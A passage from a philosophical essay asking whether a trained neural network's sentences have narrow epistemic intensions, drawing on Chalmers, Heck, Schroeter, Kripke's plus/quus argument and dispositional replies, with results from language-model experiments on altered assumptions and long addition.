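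| How we define the ideal verdict | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the network's developers would mark as correct | true | false |
| The answer that good reasoning supports, if considered answers count for more | true | true |
| The most likely immediate answer | false | false |
| The most common answer after 1,000 tokens of reasoning | true | true |

Only the definition that uses external facts separates A from B. It makes premise 2 false, because the same thought would be a priori for one duplicate and not for the other. The definition that uses norms gives the same result for both networks, but we can't work out that result from the weights alone, because we also need to know whether considered answers count for more. The last two definitions each give the same result for A and B, but the two results differ, so the sentence's epistemic intension would depend on which definition we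 chose.

We can also write this with functions. Let *w* be the weights and architecture, *h* the network's history and surroundings, *n* the norms of reasoning, and *s* the stipulated settings. The content *C* is then one of the following:

- *C* = *F*(*w*, *h*), which can differ between duplicates because *h* can.
- *C* = *F*(*w*, *n*), which cannot differ between duplicates if *n* is the same in every possible case.
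- *C* = *F*ₛ(*w*), where each choice of *s* gives a different function of the weights, though two such functions may happen to agree.

Some definitions that seem to use only norms or stipulations also depend on external facts. Defining content as "the answer under whatever decoding rule the operator has chosen" makes it depend on the operator, whereas naming a particular rule does not. Similarly, if a norm counts a belief as justified only when it comes from a process that is reliable in the thinker's surroundings, two duplicates in different surroundings could get different verdicts, even if the norm holds necessarily. The second formula therefore guarantees narrowness only if the norms hold necessarily and their application to the network does not depend on *h*.

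### Why supervenience is a weak result

One set of properties *supervenes* on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, but El Greco did not paint it. The arrangement of colours therefore supervenes on the painting's microphysical properties, but who painted it does not. Epistemic intensions supervene on the weights and architecture if they cannot differ without a difference in the weights or architecture.

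Necessary facts can't make supervenience fail. If a norm of reasoning holds in every possible case, it can't differ between two networks with the same weights, so it can't be what makes them differ. But this is also why supervenience shows so little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today. The sum can't change at all, so it can't change without her outfit changing, even though her outfit obviously doesn't determine the sum.

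Useless narrow contents are just as easy to find. Bourget and Mendelovici note that we could assign the content "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought, and duplicates would never differ in content. For networks, we could call a sentence true at every scenario if the network has an even number of positive weights, and false at every scenario otherwise. This function depends only on the weights but has nothing to do with what the sentence means. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude that claims about content "in the head" are uninteresting until we say what further conditions the content must meet. Bourget and Mendelovici think the essential condition is that the thinker actually represents the content. They also want the internal state to *make it the case* that the thinker represents it, which is more than supervenience requires.

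If an epistemic intension depends partly on necessary norms of reasoning, it can be narrow, or the same in all duplicates, without depending wholly on the weights. Chalmers argues that if mental properties are the same in all duplicates, they depend wholly on internal properties. He assumes that internal properties can vary independently of external ones, and that mental properties depend wholly on some combination of the two. The second assumption is false if epistemic intensions depend partly on necessary norms of reasoning, because these norms are neither internal properties of the thinker nor features of the surroundings that could vary.

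A verdict is *derivable* from the weights if someone with the weights, the architecture and the definition could work it out by computation alone. Derivability is more demanding than supervenience. Two lies can't differ in whether they are permissible unless they differ in some other way, such as the liars' intentions. But even with a complete record of what a liar said, knew and intended, we can't work out whether the lie was permissible unless we also know some moral truths. Similarly, even with a complete record of a network's computations, we might not be able to work out which of its answers good reasoning supports.

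One could object that the norms of reasoning are a priori, so an ideal reasoner with only the weights could work out the norms and then the verdict. This may be true, but supervenience doesn't guarantee it, because even logically necessary relations need not be knowable a priori. We also can't use the objection to define ideal reasoning, because we would already need to know what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

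Chalmers says that reducing something like epistemic content to naturalistic terms is "likely to be a major project in its own right", and he doesn't claim that such content is derivable in those terms. Stanley, in *Constructing Meanings*, credits him with separating two questions: what kind of thing a content is, and what makes a particular mental state have it. Defining an intension as a function answers the first. Schiffer (2002), in *Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics*, frames the second in terms of a relation *R*, fixed by the thinker's internal state, that ties each thought to its intension. He complains that Chalmers more or less postulates contents of this kind instead of showing that they exist. A definition of ideal reasoning for networks would answer part of this complaint by specifying *R*.

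### Four tests for a definition

A successful definition of ideal reasoning for networks has to do four things.

**The definition must fix a verdict for each scenario.** The verdict should be "indeterminate" only when the sentence itself is, not when the model runs out of context window. Merely stating that some function from scenarios to verdicts exists doesn't fix the verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* raises this problem for a different theory, which treats narrow content as a function from a thinker's environment to the ordinary content of a thought. The theory gives no procedure for finding the function that belongs to a particular mental state, and many such functions could not be the content of any state.

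**The definition must separate errors from competence.** If a network gets a sum wrong, the definition must be able to count the answer as a mistake without changing what the network's symbols mean. Rules of inference specify which inferences are permissible, so a description of the inferences a network usually makes may not be enough. But the definition must not correct too much. If a network consistently uses "fruit" as cooks do, replacing its answers with a botanist's would give the word a different meaning.

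**The definition must not presuppose the content it defines.** We can't define ideal reasoning about fruit as applying "fruit" to exactly the things the network means by it, because that meaning is what we are trying to find. Bourget and Mendelovici warn against a similar circle, defining narrow content as whatever apriority depends on and then defining apriority as having a necessary narrow content. Premise 1 carries a related risk because it assumes that the duplicates understand D, and a definition that starts from the weights alone can't assume that the network's tokens already express the scenario.

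**The definition must use no external facts.** Otherwise, duplicates could differ in content, so the content would not be narrow. Scenarios may still *describe* external facts, such as how Bert's community uses "arthritis". The test permits normative facts, so a definition could pass all four tests and still yield verdicts that nobody could derive from the weights alone. It also permits stipulated choices, so two definitions with different settings could both pass and yield different verdicts about the bowl. We would then need some further reason to call either verdict ideal.

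## Can a trained network take a scenario as actual and reason from it a priori?

Epistemic intensions depend on conditionals that hold a priori, such as "if our lakes contain XYZ, then water is XYZ". A network learned everything it can do from data, including how to use the words "if" and "water", but this doesn't rule out a priori conclusions. An ability can come from experience even when the justification for the beliefs it produces doesn't depend on experience.

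### Causes and justifications

Heck (2018), in *The Frontloading Argument*, compares Chalmers's account of justification with that of the logician Gottlob Frege. For Frege, whether a truth is a priori depends on the ultimate ground of its justification, not on the psychological conditions that let someone think of it or on how anybody came to believe it. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, draw the same distinction when they say that experience often helps to cause our knowledge of a priori conditionals without justifying it. They argue that even if nobody could have the concept of water without encountering water, the encounter would not help justify such a conditional.

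A network's training text might contain thousands of correct sums and thousands of statements that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Training adjusts the weights in the same way for both, but each sum has a proof, while only testimony supports the claim about Canberra. So we can't tell whether the XYZ conditional is like the sums or like the claim about Canberra just from knowing that the weights came from data.

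It is also unclear what would count as experience for a network. The notion is hard to explain even in the human case. Farley reports that the epistemologist Albert Casullo found that every armchair attempt to define justification by experience had failed, and proposed investigating it empirically instead. Training text might be like testimony, which gives a person evidence, or like evolution, which shapes an animal's habits without giving it evidence.

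We can avoid this choice by taking "a priori" to mean only that a warrant independent of experience exists. The network's training history then makes no difference to what is a priori for it. If the term meant instead that data had played no evidential role in the network's own belief, duplicates with different training histories could differ in what is a priori for them. We still need a reason to think that warrants independent of experience exist for conditionals about water.

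### Suspending empirical belief

Chalmers has two routes to this conclusion. In the first, which he and Jackson describe, we imagine a subject who suspends all empirical belief, as Descartes tried to do, and then receives the information in PQTI. The subject could work out the structure, behaviour, composition and appearance of everything nearby, and from these work out ordinary truths, such as that water is H₂O. Since the subject needs no other empirical information, they could also know the conditional "if PQTI, then water is H₂O" without knowing whether PQTI is true.

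*Constructing the World* gives this argument less than two pages and, as Heck notes, calls it "somewhat flat-footed". One problem is that we can be wrong about what counts as suspending all empirical belief, particularly when the dispute is about which beliefs are empirical.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that our reasoning about imaginary cases relies on theories and methods we have absorbed from our scientific culture. On this view, someone can work out a conditional from the armchair without knowing it a priori. Chalmers and Jackson quote this view in order to oppose it. Pickel (2016), in *Frontloading, Supposition, and Contraction*, argues similarly that empirical information can contaminate reasoning even after the thinker suspends belief in that information. Empiricists could then use thought experiments freely without accepting any substantive a priori truths.

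A network without access to tools or the internet can't investigate the world while it reasons. Telling it to forget all the chemistry it has learned changes its input but not its weights. An engineer could try to remove the chemistry by further training, but that would produce a different network. The new network might also use "water" differently, since the original learned both the word and the formula from the same texts.

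We therefore can't carry out the suspension on the network we are studying. We can still ask whether a good argument leads from the scenario to the verdict without using any learned chemical fact as a premise. If one does, the conditional could be a priori for the network, but we couldn't establish that from the network's answer, because the learned facts were available to it throughout.

### Frontloading and Heck's objection

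The second route is frontloading, which in Donaldson's reconstruction moves the thinker's evidence E into the "if" clause. Polger illustrates this with gravity in *Review of David J. Chalmers' Constructing the World*. We need an empirical law to predict how fast an object of a certain mass will accelerate, but if we put the law into the "if" clause, the resulting conditional is plausibly a priori. Polger finds the strategy enticing but isn't convinced that it describes how we reason about cases. Even the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's story might rest on something other than a priori reasoning.

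Frontloading can also make the base too large. If E includes "the oceans contain water", the new conditional no longer takes us from a description without the word "water" to a conclusion about water. Chalmers responds with the *Core Knowability thesis*, which says that anyone who can know a truth at all can know it on the basis of core evidence. Core evidence, K, consists of introspection of one's own experiences and perception of simple qualities such as shape and colour. The argument then runs as follows:

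1. "If PQTI and K, then S" is a priori, by frontloading.
2. "If PQTI, then K" is a priori, because PQTI already covers experiences and shapes, and truths about colour plausibly follow from it.
3. So "if PQTI, then S" is a priori.

Heck grants the frontloading step for the sake of argument and objects to the use of core evidence. Step 1 is correct only if K is everything the thinker relied on, so any background knowledge the thinker used has to go into the "if" clause too. The Core Knowability thesis must therefore be that core evidence is enough without any background knowledge. This is a very strong claim, because it implies that we could reason a priori from the way things look and feel to the conclusion that water is H₂O, whereas PQTI at least includes the chemical composition of the lakes. Heck shows that this claim, together with other assumptions Chalmers already needs, implies a priori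 scrutability without any frontloading, so anyone who doubts a priori scrutability will also doubt the claim.

A doubter may think that some inferences depend on background *facts* that the thinker has never believed or considered. Heck cites evidence that children prefer to sort things into natural kinds from such an early age that the preference may be innate. This preference leads to knowledge in a world with many natural kinds, but might not in a world with few. Chalmers replies that for every such inference there is a similar one that states the background fact as a premise, which we can then frontload. But this premise isn't core evidence, so Chalmers needs the strong thesis to remove it. Heck concludes that the reply is circular, because the strong thesis is true only if we can do without inferences that depend on background facts.

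Repeating the procedure doesn't help either. Suppose core evidence K₁ supports a background claim E₁ only given E₂, and core evidence K₂ supports E₂ only given E₁. Frontloading gives us "if K₁ and E₂, then E₁" and "if K₂ and E₁, then E₂". If K₁ and K₂ are true but E₁ and E₂ are false, each conditional is still true, because its "if" clause is false. So we can't derive either background claim from the core evidence.

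Networks seem especially likely to have habits of this kind. Training might dispose a network to treat all the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes as one substance without giving it anything like the belief that the world contains natural kinds, so there would be no belief to frontload. The training text that produced the habit would be too long for the prompt. Even if it fitted, the same information would still be in the weights, and we couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the network had used the prompt or the weights.

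Chalmers's view of "water" is more secure than his general argument. A canonical description gives the location of every molecule, so an ideal reasoner could tell from it whether the lakes contain one liquid or twenty. Heck accepts that Chalmers might be able to defend a priori scrutability one subject at a time, and "water" looks like one of the easier subjects.

### Schroeter's objection

The philosopher Laura Schroeter questions whether speakers have fixed standards for applying a word. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, explains that in Schroeter's model, using a concept is a kind of improvisation. To answer "what is water?", a speaker should look back over how people have used the word and find the best interpretation of that whole practice. The speaker has no rule that must be kept whatever happens next. The stronger scrutability theses assume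 different norms for answering such questions, and philosophers who think that meaning depends on our surroundings have reason to reject the norms those theses assume.

Rupert adds that our interactions with the world change how we are disposed to apply a concept without changing its content. Reasoning might not reveal these changes in advance, even to someone with a complete description of the interactions. So supposing that something happened could lead to different verdicts from living through it. For a network, supposing is like having a thousand documents put in its prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, and living through something is like being trained further on the same documents, which changes them. The resulting verdicts about "water" may differ.

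Chalmers replied to Schroeter and two other critics in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense* (2014). Chalmers and Jackson had earlier answered objections of this kind using the discovery that people had been calling two different minerals "jade". Speakers concluded that there are two sorts of jade. If the evidence made this the rational conclusion, someone could have reached it beforehand by considering the same evidence as a hypothesis. If the evidence left the choice open, the old concept was indeterminate in that case, and speakers refined it afterwards. This account of jade is plausible, but it assumes that reasoning in advance can reveal what the rational response would be, which Rupert denies.

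Schroeter's model would also threaten the narrowness of a network's intensions. The practice behind a network's word "water" consists mostly of text that people wrote. If the best interpretation of that text fixed the word's content, two networks with the same weights but different training texts could mean different things by it. Chalmers could avoid this by putting the training history into the scenario, as he does with the community's use of "arthritis". The two networks would then have the same intension but different histories at the centres of their actual scenarios.

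### Asking a network about XYZ

Swanson's *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* describes the standard analysis, on which supposing something means temporarily adding it to what one accepts and reasoning as if one believed it. The XYZ case also requires giving up something one accepts, since the new proposition conflicts with known chemistry. We can suppose that proposition in either of two modes, which Eva, Shear and Fitelson call indicative and subjunctive in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. The same distinction separates epistemic from subjunctive intensions.

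Suppose a user writes: "It turns out that the chemists were wrong. The clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes, rain and taps around you has always been a compound called XYZ, and none of it is H₂O. Is water XYZ?" On Chalmers's account, the answer should be yes. But the network's actual answer could come from at least four sources:

| Source of the answer | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The scenario, taken as actual | Yes |
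| The scenario, taken as counterfactual | No |
| The remembered fact that water is H₂O | No |
| Remembered philosophy papers | No if the network follows Putnam on Twin Earth, yes if it follows Chalmers |

The network may therefore be effectively quoting Chalmers when it says "yes", and correctly answering a different question when it says "no". Changing the grammar of the question would help separate these cases. A network that follows the wording should switch from "yes" to "no" when asked what *would have been* true if the lakes had contained XYZ, whereas one that just repeats the chemical formula should say "no" both times.

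Less famous cases would also help. Chalmers and Jackson consider a scenario in which two different liquids fill the lakes and oceans in roughly equal amounts, and judge that there would be two sorts of water. If there were one main liquid and small pockets of another, we might count only the main one as water. They also imagine a city-dweller who uses "water" for whatever comes out of taps and a beach-dweller who uses it for whatever is in the oceans. If the taps supply XYZ and the oceans contain H₂O, the two speakers should give different answers about what water is. A network has learned from writers of both kinds, so its answer might depend on whether the prompt mentions taps or beaches first.

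The same approach works for names. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel stole the proof. Most readers judge that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, although "the man who proved incompleteness" would pick out Schmidt. A tester could replace Gödel with a little-known mathematician and change the theorem, so that the network couldn't just repeat Kripke's verdict. The network might still have learned the general pattern of such verdicts from philosophers. But if it extends the pattern correctly to new names and new liquids, it has learned something very close to how people use these words.

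The words "around you" are also ambiguous, and the verdict depends on which surroundings count as the thinker's own. For a network, "the liquid around you" might mean the coolant in a data centre's pipes. But the liquid most relevant to its word "water" is probably the one that the writers of its training text drank and swam in. A full scenario would describe those writers and how the network at the centre is related to them. The short prompt omits these facts, so the network has to assume them.

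### Experiments with altered assumptions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested how well language models reason under unfamiliar assumptions. They treated each task as a function from an input and a "world" (a set of conditions, such as the number base used in arithmetic) to an output. They compared this with theories of meaning that evaluate sentences at possible worlds. Each of their 11 tasks had a familiar version and an altered version that called for the same general method. They used a simpler question, the *comprehension check*, to test whether the model had understood the altered condition. For addition in base 9, for example, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one.

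The table gives some of the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task and alteration | Familiar version correct | Altered version correct | Comprehension check correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical inference, with premises that violate common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
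| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Coordinates of objects, with the compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new condition but often failed to apply it. It did better when the condition was more common. For example, it was better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so the first score greatly understated what the model could do with the same weights.

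The logic task is the most like the XYZ prompt. The models had to judge whether premises implied a conclusion, and Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to conflict with common sense. On the original problems, they also asked the four models which premises and conclusions were true. All four reasoned more accurately when they had classed more of the premises as true, and when the correct answer matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true. Neither factor affects whether an argument is valid. The contamination that Pickel describes would produce errors of this kind, although Pickel's claim is about justification and the experiment measured only accuracy.

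These models are more than three years old and far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Most of the tasks also differ from Chalmers's scenarios. Switching to base 9 changes what the numeral "57" stands for, whereas the XYZ scenario is meant to change the facts but not the meaning of "water". So a network could do arithmetic perfectly in every base and still answer the XYZ question from memory.

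A tester could still usefully check comprehension by asking the network what the lakes contain before asking whether water is XYZ. If it replies that they contain XYZ and then says that water is H₂O, it has understood the description, so we would look to its memory or a counterfactual reading to explain the second answer. Neither explanation would show that the network's sentence "water is XYZ" is false at the scenario, because the sentence's intension depends on the verdict that good reasoning would support.

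### Terms for experience

An ideal version of the prompt would contain a full canonical description, including Q, the truths about conscious experience. Chalmers and Jackson say Q should pick out experiences directly by their character. The description "the experience that ripe tomatoes usually cause" wouldn't qualify, because it identifies an experience by its cause.

*The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* illustrates the problem with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical truths about colour vision but has only seen in black and white. On the paper's view, Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red. A network trained only on text could be in a worse position, since Mary has at least seen shades of grey. If the network has no experiences, it may be able to use the phrase about tomatoes, but it presumably lacks the concept that Q requires. Ideal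 reasoning wouldn't supply that concept, since the idealization doesn't change the thinker's concepts.

This would affect many words besides those for colour. Chalmers and Jackson hold that we apply "hot" and "green", and plausibly "water" and "tiger", partly by how things appear to us. Chalmers also suggests that truths about space and time may be scrutable from truths about experiences and causes. If the words for space and time depend on concepts of experience, a network without those concepts might not fully understand the physical part of the description either.

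One solution is to build the network's scenarios from whatever basic concepts it has. Chalmers allows that there may be more than one suitable set, and admits that the contents of the basic concepts need a separate account. Duplicate networks would have corresponding basic concepts, so their contents could still be narrow. But two of our scenarios that differ only in what red looks like would be a single scenario for a network without experiences. Its word "red" would then have a different intension from ours.

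### Partial descriptions

The XYZ prompt avoids most of these difficulties because it is short and uses everyday words. Chalmers and Jackson don't require the "if" clause of an a priori conditional to be in the language of physics, and Gettier's story doesn't use that language. So a short description might also determine a network's verdict on some sentences.

However, a short description works only if the network's words "clear", "drinkable" and "lake" already have the right contents, so a theory that explains the content of "water" this way must also explain the contents of those words.

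Short descriptions also leave gaps. Chalmers and Jackson give the example "if this glass contains H₂O, it contains water", which isn't a priori, because one also has to know how H₂O behaves and where it occurs. The conditional becomes a priori only when the "if" clause includes that information. The XYZ prompt leaves out the oceans, so a network may treat them as containing the same liquid as the lakes, because its training text implies that this is true of the real world. Its verdict would then rest partly on the empirical knowledge that frontloading was supposed to move into the prompt. The user can add sentences about the oceans and the liquid inside living things, but each addition fills only a gap that the user has noticed.

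## Can ideal reasoning be defined by what the network is disposed to say?

A network has a definite probability of giving each possible answer to every prompt that fits in its context window, even if nobody ever types the prompt. It therefore has precise *dispositions*, which are facts about what it would do under given conditions. (A glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if somebody hit it.) We could define ideal reasoning by using the answers the network is disposed to give, perhaps under ideal conditions, wherever its actual answers are missing or wrong. The best-known objection to definitions of this kind comes from Saul Kripke's work on what it takes to follow a rule.

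### Plus and quus

Kripke set out the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He doesn't fully endorse it, and presents it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past they used "+" for a different function, *quus*:

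- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57.
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

All of the person's past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. According to the sceptic, someone who wants to go on using "+" as before should therefore answer 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and he argues that no such fact can be found. The sceptic even grants the person perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, so the problem isn't a lack of evidence about what the person meant.

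If the person replies that they learned a general rule, such as "add each column from right to left, and carry when necessary", the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too. The same is true if a network recites the rule and adds that it works for numbers of any length. This excludes quus only if "any" has its usual meaning, which the sceptic will also question.

A more promising reply is that the person was already *disposed* to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke has three objections. People have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so their dispositions cover only part of the addition function. They are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to "19 + 19". If Smith's dispositions fixed what he means by "+", 28 would be the correct answer. Finally, someone who means addition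 *should* answer 125, whereas a disposition only concerns what they *would* answer.

An obvious response is to use the answers that people would give under ideal conditions. *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (Guardo, 2012) explains that if these are simply the conditions in which people answer correctly, the definition is circular, because correctness is what we were trying to define. If they are something like having a far larger brain, it is unclear what anyone would say. Kripke asks how he could tell what would happen "if my brain were stuffed with extra brain matter". He might go mad, or start giving answers that fit a function other than addition.

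### Sums that overflow the context window

A network's context window makes the problem about large numbers exact. Suppose a network has a window of 1,024 tokens and uses one token per digit. To add two *n*-digit numbers, it needs 2*n* tokens for the numbers, two for the plus and equals signs, and up to *n* + 1 for the answer, which makes 3*n* + 3. Two 340-digit numbers need 1,023 tokens, so their sum fits, but two 341-digit numbers need 1,026, which is too many. A window of a million tokens would raise the limit only to 333,332 digits, and any written reasoning would lower it.

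*Windowed addition* gives *x* + *y* if *x*, *y* and *x* + *y* have at most 1,022 digits in total, and 5 otherwise. If the network correctly answers every written-out sum that fits in its window, its answers all match both addition and windowed addition. They also match infinitely many other functions that give something other than 5 for the longer sums.

The network may also have dispositions about larger numbers in a shorter notation, such as a disposition to answer "10⁴⁰⁰ + 10⁴⁰⁰" with "2 × 10⁴⁰⁰". The sceptic can then choose a function that diverges from addition only for numbers that the network can't name in any notation. There are such numbers because the network's window can hold only finitely many texts, about 50,000¹⁰²⁴ if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Kripke similarly redefines quaddition to diverge only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add them.

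An engineer could lengthen the window, but would have to decide how. In some designs, training produces a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, so the weights include 1,024 lists and none for position 1,025. The engineer could reuse old lists, make up new ones or train the network on longer texts. Or the engineer could keep the same window and drop the oldest tokens, which would delete the start of the first number before the network had finished the sum. These methods can lead to different answers to the same 341-digit sum, and nothing in the weights makes one of them the right way to extend the network.

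Other designs calculate positions with a formula that also works beyond the usual limit. The weights and architecture then do determine probabilities for longer sums, but the answers may be wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths used in training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. It also examines six published methods for improving performance on longer numbers. Many of them helped, some considerably, but none prevented the collapse. If dispositions alone fixed meaning, "+" in such a model would stand for a function that equals addition up to a certain length and gives irregular results beyond it.

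Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. That seems too strong, because Kripke's argument would apply equally to a network that made no errors at any length it could handle. The experiments do show that we can't find out what a network means by "+" just by running it on longer and longer inputs.

### The effect on epistemic intensions

The choice of function changes the epistemic intensions of the network's sentences:

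| Sentence | If "+" means addition | If "+" means quus | If "+" means windowed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "68 + 57 = 125" | True at every scenario | False at every scenario | True at every scenario |
| "There are 68 + 57 apples in the barn" | True where there are 125 apples | True where there are 5 apples | True where there are 125 apples |
| "10⁴⁰⁰ + 10⁴⁰⁰ = 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰" | True at every scenario | False at every scenario | False at every scenario |

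Other words raise the same problem. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, notes that if someone means *horse* by "horse", there are infinitely many truths about where the word applies, including to horses on Alpha Centauri. The problem is worse for a network, because canonical descriptions don't fit in its context window, so it has no dispositions about almost any full scenario. If we used only the dispositions it has, nearly every sentence would be indeterminate in nearly every scenario. If we instead allowed any function that agrees with the network on short descriptions, "water" could pick out the drinkable liquid in those cases and sand in all the others.

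### Idealization as in physics

Jerry Fodor replied to Kripke that scientists use idealizations without knowing everything that would happen if they were true. For example, we know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though we don't know everything else about a world with ideal gases. Boghossian accepts this point. If someone could survive the journey to Alpha Centauri, we can be fairly sure that they would call the horses there "horses", even if we know little else about what they would do.

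Simon Blackburn made a related point about fragility. A glass is disposed to break at infinitely many places and times, including on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. He suggests that a person's dispositions extend in the same way, so that the right answer to an enormous sum is the one the person would get by repeating, enough times, the procedures they are disposed to use.

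This works well for a change of location. The same network would give the same probabilities in a data centre on Alpha Centauri, just as the glass would break there. But lengthening its context window changes the network itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian drew this distinction in later work. The glass can keep its physical nature on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean the person has the potential to become world champion.

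Some idealizations are clearly illegitimate. We can't credit a tortoise with the ability to overtake a hare because a much bigger and faster tortoise would do it. In 1989 Boghossian thought Kripke had to show that enlarging a person's memory was illegitimate in the same way. Kripke's case is stronger for networks, because we can describe several ways to lengthen a context window, and the resulting networks may give different answers. Physicists have a theory of which features of a gas to ignore, and real gases behave more like ideal ones as the pressure falls. We have no such theory for choosing between enlarged networks.

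Blackburn's mention of "procedures" is also a problem, because using a procedure means following a rule, and dispositions were supposed to explain what following a rule is. We could look for the procedure in the network's internal mechanisms, but then those mechanisms, rather than the network's dispositions to answer, would explain rule-following.

### Dispositions to correct oneself

People often withdraw a wrong answer when they check it. Similarly, a network that first answers 28 to "19 + 19" might write out the columns and change its answer to 38. Perhaps the correct answer is the one that a person or network would settle on after checking. This definition is attractive because nobody else needs to supply the answer.

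Guardo objects that some speakers aren't disposed to withdraw their wrong answers, and that others are disposed to withdraw their right ones. One network could behave in both ways, depending on what the user writes next. Suppose we observe the following:

| The user's next message | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Check this by writing out the columns." | 28 | 38 |
| "Are you sure?" | 28 | 28 |
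| "My teacher says it's 28." | 38 | 28 |

We can tell that the network corrected itself in the first case and made a mistake in the last only because we already know the sum. If every change of answer counted as a correction, 28 would be correct in the last case. If only improvements counted, we would need to know the correct answer to apply the definition. We could avoid both problems by always using the same checking prompt, but a network that never carries would then keep answering 28.

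It might help to consider more of the network's dispositions. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that base a word's meaning on a single disposition to use it. A network that answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 may also accept that 19 + 19 is twice 19, and that twice 19 is 38. The answer 28 conflicts with much else the network would say, which is a reason to call it a mistake. This seems right for isolated slips. But we still need to know which dispositions to discount when they conflict, and even all of the network's dispositions together don't cover numbers it can't name.

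### Composite dispositions

The most detailed recent defence of dispositions is Jared Warren's "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020). "Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains Warren's three kinds of disposition:

- A *simple* disposition is to give the answer directly, as with small numbers.
- A *complex* disposition is to reach it in several steps. Asked for 1,091 + 2,906, a person would add the columns one by one and get 3,997.
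- A *composite* disposition consists of linked dispositions that would together produce the answer, even if the person would die before completing all the steps.

For any column of an enormous sum, a person is disposed to add the two digits and any carry correctly. Warren concludes that they have a composite disposition to give the total.

Defining ideal reasoning by what a network is disposed to say works surprisingly well. For example, when adding two numbers, each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, each only a few tokens long. If a network gets all 200 right, we can link its answers together to add numbers of any length, without changing its weights or enlarging its context window. We can also discount occasional slips by taking the network's most likely answer for each column. A network that gets each column right with an independent probability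 of 99% would complete a 340-column sum correctly only about 3% of the time, but its most likely answers would still combine into the right total.

However, something has to link the columns. An operator could write a program that presents them to the network one at a time, stores each digit of the answer and passes on the carry. Another program could use the same 200 answers but discard every carry after column 340. The network would respond to each column in the same way under both programs, since it never sees how many columns came before, so the difference lies entirely in the program. Choosing the first program is therefore a stipulation. It is much more natural than the second, but whether that makes it correct is a question about the norms of reasoning.

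Barman and colleagues tested whether models could link the steps themselves. They gave the models a rule for adding two numbers, which was to add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, and repeat this on the remaining digits. They used 100 problems at each length from 5 to 35 digits, in steps of five. From the shortest numbers to the longest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%.

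Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, so their scores matter less than a mismatch between answers and written steps. At five digits, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct sums but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of them. We would conclude from its final answers that it could add five-digit numbers quite reliably, but we might get a different function from the steps it wrote.

Composite dispositions also don't help with systematic errors, so Warren adds conditions. Roughly, the answers that count are those a person would give in the great majority of *normal* situations, and would keep giving when they rechecked. In a normal situation, nothing interferes with the person's cognitive functioning. For example, they aren't drunk or exhausted, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air.

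These conditions exclude many human errors, but a network can make errors even when its hardware and software are working as they should. If it never carries when adding, it will answer "19 + 19" with 28 in all normal situations, however often it rechecks. Warren's definition then implies that its "+" means addition without carrying.

Normal functioning raises a further difficulty. Guardo points out that Warren understands a thing's function in terms of its history, just as biologists might say that hearts are for pumping blood because this is why they evolved. A network's function would then depend on how and why people trained it, so two networks with the same weights could have different functions and different contents. It is easy to confuse what a network does with what it is for, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) treats Kripke's remarks on machines as one long commentary on the danger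 of moving from one to the other.

### Ideal conditions without semantic terms

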